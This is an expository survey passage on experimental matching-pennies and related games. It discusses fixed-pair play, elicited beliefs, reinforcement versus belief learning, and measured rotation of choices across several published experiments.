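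In some continuous-time experiments, subjects choose from a range of positions or prices instead of a few actions. In *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins studied a market whose only equilibrium has sellers charging different prices. Learning models predict that this equilibrium is stable under one of the experiment's two sets of parameters and unstable under the other. Prices were close to the equilibrium distribution in the stable case but skewed towards higher prices in the unstable one. Average behaviour also departed from equilibrium in the unstable version of rock-paper-scissors.

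In *Eigenmanifold in Game*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from such experiments, including location games from Charness, Friedman, Gong and Smith (2026). They divided the range of choices into intervals, measured the net flow between each pair of intervals, and compared it with the patterns implied by the replicator equations. The match was significant in all 60 combinations of game and number of intervals. But these tests treat each pair of intervals as a separate observation, so dividing the same choices into 100 intervals instead of 10 raises the sample from 45 to 4,950. The p-values fall from around 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁸⁰ as the intervals get finer, even though the subjects' behaviour is the same.

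The change in direction is stronger evidence. In the location games, choices drifted down in small moves and occasionally jumped back up when one parameter was low, but crept up and jumped down when it was high. The replicator equations predict both patterns without any fitting, and, as in the Michigan games, a fixed habit cannot explain the reversal.

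## Experiments with fixed pairs

In the group experiments, subjects played against a whole population or met a new partner in every round. When the same two people play each other every round, each has a reason to study the other and to be unpredictable.

### What a fixed partner changes

If both players best-reply to the coin their opponent showed last, the pair goes clockwise through the four cells and each player wins half the rounds. The row player's best reply is to copy the column player's last coin. A column player who notices this habit can switch coins in every round and win every time. The pair then alternates between (Heads, Tails) and (Tails, Heads), which are diagonally opposite cells, so the rotation ends.

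Finding a pattern in an opponent's play helps little when opponents keep changing. It is more useful against a fixed partner, though that partner may react to being exploited. Fixed pairing does not change the equilibrium of the repeated game. The payoffs still add up to a constant, so tossing a coin in every round remains the only safe plan.

Fixed pairs also make the statistics simpler, because each pair is a separate observation. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, point out that a subject who changes partners carries information from one opponent to the next, so the opponents' choices are no longer independent.

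### Which habits make a pair rotate

With one person per role, u and v are always +1 or −1. In the angular momentum of a move, v(t)u(t + 1) − u(t)v(t + 1), the first term is +1 if the row player copies the column player's previous coin and −1 if not. The second term adds 1 if the column player shows the opposite of the row player's previous coin and subtracts 1 if not. If f is the share of all choices that would have beaten the partner's previous coin, the average angular momentum is therefore

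4f − 2.

A player who best-replies to the opponent's previous coin stays after a win and switches after a loss. If players switch with probability w after a win and l after a loss, then f = (1 − w + l)/2 and the average is 2(l − w), so both depend only on the difference l − w.

| Habit | Switches after a win | Switches after a loss | Average angular momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tossing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
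| Too much alternation | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Inertia | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Mild win-stay, lose-shift | 40% | 60% | 0.4 |
| The reverse habit | 60% | 40% | −0.4 |
| One player with each of the last two habits | – | – | 0 |

People who try to be random usually alternate too much. A partner can easily exploit someone who switches 60% of the time, winning 60% of the rounds by always expecting a switch. But alternation doesn't favour rotation in either direction. If everyone in a group has this habit, the expected next state, measured from the centre, is −0.2 times the current one, so the group tends to jump across the centre to the other side.

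Win-stay, lose-shift produces clockwise rotation. With four such players in each role, the average angular momentum is 0.1, a quarter of the value for a pair and the same as in the earlier example of losers who switch with probability 0.2. When people have different habits, the resulting rotations can cancel out, so a group without net rotation may still contain many people who react to the last coin.

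A single pair's path has no radius to shrink or grow, so experiments with fixed pairs can show whether people react to each other, but not whether a population's cycles would close. They also need long sessions, because a single move has a standard deviation of about 1.4 when both players toss coins. The difference l − w would have to be about 18 percentage points over 60 rounds for the pair's average to lie two standard errors from zero, but only 4.5 points over 1,000 rounds.

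### Choices with and without information

In *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, Mookherjee and Sopher (1994) had two groups of ten pairs play matching pennies repeatedly. Players in one group learned about their opponent's past choices and payoffs, and players in the other did not. The uninformed players' choices depended on how their own past choices had turned out, as reinforcement rules assume, and they tended to stick with the same action. The informed players' choices were much closer to independent random draws.

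One might expect the opposite from fictitious play, which requires the information that the second group lacked. Players who could see their partner's record did not follow it in any obvious way. They may have been trying to be unpredictable, which they could do better once they understood that someone was playing against them.

Reinforcement learning also explained play well in larger games. *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (1997), by the same two economists, used constant-sum games with four or six actions per player and varied the size of the payoffs. Play differed substantially from equilibrium. The model that explained it best assumed that players weight each action by its average payoff so far, relative to the other actions.

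### Beliefs that do not settle

Experimenters usually have to guess what subjects believe. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, asked them. New York University students played the following game 60 times, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column plays Green | Column plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Row plays Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

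The row player gains from a match and the column player from a mismatch, and in equilibrium both play Green 40% of the time. In the main experiment, 28 subjects played in fixed pairs. Before each round, they wrote down how likely they thought their partner was to choose each colour. A scoring rule paid up to 10 cents per round for accuracy, and subjects could maximize their expected payment by reporting honestly. Other subjects played without stating beliefs or with a new partner in every round.

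The stated probability of Red changed by 0.28 on average from one round to the next. If partners had chosen independently at the equilibrium rates, fictitious play beliefs would have changed by about 0.04 per round over the session, and by less than 0.01 at the end. The gap between stated and fictitious play beliefs averaged about 0.25 and did not narrow over time.

A short memory alone cannot explain the swings. Beliefs that counted each round about 0.4 times as much as the next would swing by a similar amount, but they would also follow the partner's latest choices. Nyarko and Schotter found that, for most subjects, the weight that brought such beliefs closest to the stated ones was near 1, which is fictitious play. The fitted line therefore ran through the middle of the swings. They suggest that subjects may have followed hunches, thinking they could do better than a simple rule.

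Subjects' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time, compared with about 55% for the beliefs implied by fictitious play and for Cournot beliefs, under which a player expects the partner to repeat the last action. Random choices would be best responses 50% of the time.

The swings brought almost no profit. Best-responding to the stated beliefs in every round would have earned an average of 4.19 points per round across the two roles, against 4.15 for fictitious play beliefs and 4 in equilibrium. Row players chose Red only 52% of the time and column players 54%, instead of the equilibrium 60%. A player who knew just those percentages and best-responded to them throughout would have averaged 4.17. The round-by-round guesses added only 0.02 points to that, so either subjects predicted their partners poorly or their partners' play had little pattern to predict.

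#### Rotation in the published counts

Rotation can be calculated from Nyarko and Schotter's counts, although they did not look for it. A best response to Cournot beliefs is a reply that would have beaten the partner's last action. Subjects in fixed pairs chose such replies in 934 of 1,680 cases, so f is 0.556 and the average angular momentum is 0.22. The standard error would be about 0.05 for 14 pairs choosing by coin toss, so the pairs rotated clockwise. They switched actions about 11 percentage points more often after a loss than after a win. For the fixed pairs who did not state beliefs, the difference was 12 points.

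With a new partner in every round, the share of such replies rises to 60.5% and the difference in switching rates to 21 points. In Xu and Wang's groups, which also changed partners every round, the difference was nearly 30 points if the switching model is right. People seem to react to the last coin about half as strongly when they keep the same partner.

This comparison is rough, because it treats choices as independent. Nyarko and Schotter concluded that the kind of matching had little effect. Stated beliefs were somewhat less volatile with changing partners, at 0.22 per round, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.54). In one of their regressions, however, choices responded more than twice as strongly to the payoffs implied by fictitious play beliefs when partners changed, and the test rejected equal behaviour under the two kinds of matching (p < 0.0001). That makes sense if people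 treat a population's past choices as information but suspect that a single partner might be choosing in order to manipulate them.

How subjects are matched within a population also matters. *When are mixed equilibria relevant?* (Friedman and Zhao, 2021) compared random pairs with a design in which each subject earned the average payoff against the whole other group. Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour relatively well in the second design, where payoffs don't depend on which opponent a subject draws.

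### The pull of one's own payoff

In equilibrium, raising the row player's payoff in one cell changes only the column player's mix. But experiments by Jack Ochs in 1995, and by others later, found that people's choices also depend on their own payoffs. Rutström and Wilcox used an extreme version of the game. The row player earned $3.80 if both chose Heads and $0.20 if both chose Tails, and the column player earned $0.20 whenever the coins differed. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Heads half the time and the column player only 5% of the time.

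In the first round, 22% to 40% of column players chose Heads, depending on the treatment. When 22% do so, Heads earns the row player 84 cents on average and Tails 16 cents, so a row player who chooses Heads for its large payoff is also making the better choice. Choosing Heads lowers the row player's earnings only once column players have learned to avoid it.

Noisy best responses explain this pull, as in the quantal response equilibrium of the game with a payoff of 5. The same theory predicts that scaling up all payoffs moves play closer to the Nash equilibrium, because mistakes then lose players more. Doubling all payoffs, for example, has the same effect as doubling the sensitivity b. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested this kind of prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* and found little support for it. A version of the theory in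 which people differ fitted significantly better.

#### Thinking ahead

Rutström and Wilcox's subjects played 36 rounds in fixed pairs, with 40 to 46 pairs in each of three treatments. The model fitted to the row players' choices includes two features that make sense only against a fixed partner.

One is the cost of the column player's future reactions. If the row player chooses Heads now, the column player will expect more Heads and avoid the cell that pays $3.80. The estimates show that row players took this into account in all three treatments. The model assumes that the effect fades by 5% to 10% per round, so the total cost of choosing Heads in the first round is 10 to 17 times its cost in the second round alone.

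The other feature lets players remember what their partner did after each of the four possible outcomes. A row player might learn, for example, that the column player usually moves to Tails after losing on Heads. These conditional memories received between 20% and 35% of the weight in the estimated beliefs. Using them helps against a predictable partner, but it also makes the player's own choices depend on the last outcome, a pattern the partner can learn.

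#### Asking about beliefs can change play

The three treatments differed in whether and how the experimenters asked players about their beliefs. One group was not asked, a second guessed the partner's next choice without a reward, and a third stated probabilities under a scoring rule like Nyarko and Schotter's. The scoring rule changed how row players chose. Without it, the model implied that row players began by expecting Heads 89% of the time, when only 40% of their partners chose it. With it, the implied expectation was 45% and the actual share was 35%. Guessing without a reward had no significant effect on play.

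Stated beliefs also predicted the row players' choices less well than beliefs inferred from past play, the reverse of Nyarko and Schotter's result. Rutström and Wilcox suspect that a large payoff attracts people almost automatically, and that having to state probabilities makes them reconsider. Neither the column players, whose payoffs were even, nor Nyarko and Schotter's subjects showed this effect. Asking about beliefs should therefore distort play little in standard matching pennies.

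### Why learning rules are hard to tell apart

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, gathered all the experiments they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added one of their own. They simulated each experiment using parameters estimated from the others, so no learning rule was tested on data used to fit it. Even a reinforcement rule with one parameter predicted play better than equilibrium did. Adding forgetting and experimentation improved its predictions, and so did allowing players to be more rational, as in a noisy form of fictitious play. Equilibrium did much worse in some experimenters' games than in others', so the results could depend on which games were included. Erev, Roth and Slonim later avoided this problem by drawing games at random.

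A rule can predict how average choices change over a hundred rounds without predicting an individual's next choice. Nyarko and Schotter scored models by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, so always predicting one half scores 0.25. In fixed pairs, Erev and Roth's rule scored 0.247, even with parameters fitted separately to each subject. Fictitious play scored 0.228, and Camerer and Ho's hybrid of reinforcement and belief learning scored 0.198. Predictions based on subjects' stated beliefs scored 0.126.

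Individual results varied widely around these averages. Stated beliefs predicted one subject's choices perfectly, but predicted several others' choices no better than chance.

Reinforcement and belief learning are especially hard to tell apart in matching pennies. Someone who repeats a winning action and switches after a loss makes the same choices as someone who best-replies to the partner's last coin, so with a memory of one round the two rules are identical. With longer memories they differ only slightly. In Nyarko and Schotter's data, the average log likelihood per choice was −0.6841 for fictitious play and −0.6854 for Cournot beliefs, against −0.6931 for coin tossing. With a difference that small, it would take about 2,300 choices for the data to favour fictitious play over Cournot beliefs by 20 to 1, and each subject made 60.

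Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, applied four statistical approaches to simulated players who followed known learning rules. All four had difficulty recovering the right rule. In a follow-up experiment designed to produce more informative data, Salmon found signs that subjects change their rule over time, which none of the rules considered so far allows.

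#### When people differ

Differences between people can also look like learning. If half the players choose Heads 70% of the time and the other half 30%, and every choice is independent of the past, then in the pooled data a player who has just chosen Heads chooses it again with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. That looks like inertia or reinforcement, though no player is reacting to past play. Wilcox showed in 2006 that estimating one set of parameters for everyone can badly bias learning models that include a player's own past choices. In Rutström and Wilcox's data, such pooling raised the estimated weight on conditional memories by 15% to 25%.

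Nyarko and Schotter's estimates of the weight subjects put on past play vary widely with the method. A weight of 1 means fictitious play and a weight of 0 means Cournot beliefs. The weights clustered around 1 when fitted to stated beliefs. When estimated from each subject's choices, they averaged about 0, and half were negative. The estimate from all subjects' choices together was 0.61. Each figure would suggest a different speed of cycling.

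Rutström and Wilcox simulated players before choosing the payoffs for their experiment. The players followed either a belief rule or Erev and Roth's reinforcement rule, with parameters estimated from Ochs's data. The two rules were easier to tell apart when the payoffs were more unequal, so the standard game is a poor choice for distinguishing them.

### Cycles in long fixed-pair play

*A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports strong cycles in an experiment where fixed pairs played two games, each with three actions per player and a single, mixed equilibrium. Learning theory predicts that play will converge to equilibrium in one game and, if payoffs are high enough, move away from it in the other. Average play was still close to equilibrium in both games, at high and low payoffs.

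Wang and Yao reanalysed six datasets from O'Neill's game and found cycles there too. Each player has four cards. The row player wins if both play their first card, or if they play two different cards from the remaining three. If players use the other three equally often, the game reduces to a form of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. Switching to the right choice gains 2 when the opponent plays the first card and 4/3 otherwise. The formula for small replicator orbits gives eigenvalues of ±0.8i, the same as the largest pair Wang and Yao calculate for the full game.

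They also predict that the strength of rotation for pairs of cards across the two players should follow the ratio 9 : 3 : 1. The match with this ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. A player's four shares always add up to one, so any net rotation involving the first card must reappear, with the opposite sign, in the other three cards combined. Averaged over equivalent pairs, the ratio therefore holds whatever people do, and the informative result is that the two players' first cards rotate at all.

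The longest sessions come from Wang and Wang (2023), in *Pulse in collapse*. At Zhejiang University, 36 fixed pairs played 1,000 rounds each of a simplified poker game with three cards and eight strategies per player. They did not see the payoff table, only both sides' choices and their own payoffs. In one of three versions, removing inferior strategies step by step leaves two per player, with payoffs that loop as in matching pennies:

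| | Column's first strategy | Column's second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's first strategy** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Row's second strategy** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player uses the first strategy two-thirds of the time. In another version, only one strategy per player survives, so there is nothing to cycle between. In the remaining version, the surviving strategies form a larger mixture. The logit dynamic predicts strong cycles in the version that reduces to the table above, no cycles in the version where one strategy per player survives, and weak cycles in the version with the larger mixture. The observed cycles matched these predictions, and the strongest ran through the four cells of the table.

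Twelve pairs played each version. In plain matching pennies, that many pairs playing 1,000 rounds would be enough to detect a difference of little more than one percentage point between the rates of switching after losses and after wins. Rotation in an experiment this long can therefore be statistically clear even if it comes from a reaction too slight for the partner to notice. Players were paid according to their rank among those in the same role and had to learn the payoffs as they played, so the size of the cycles may be different for people who know the game.
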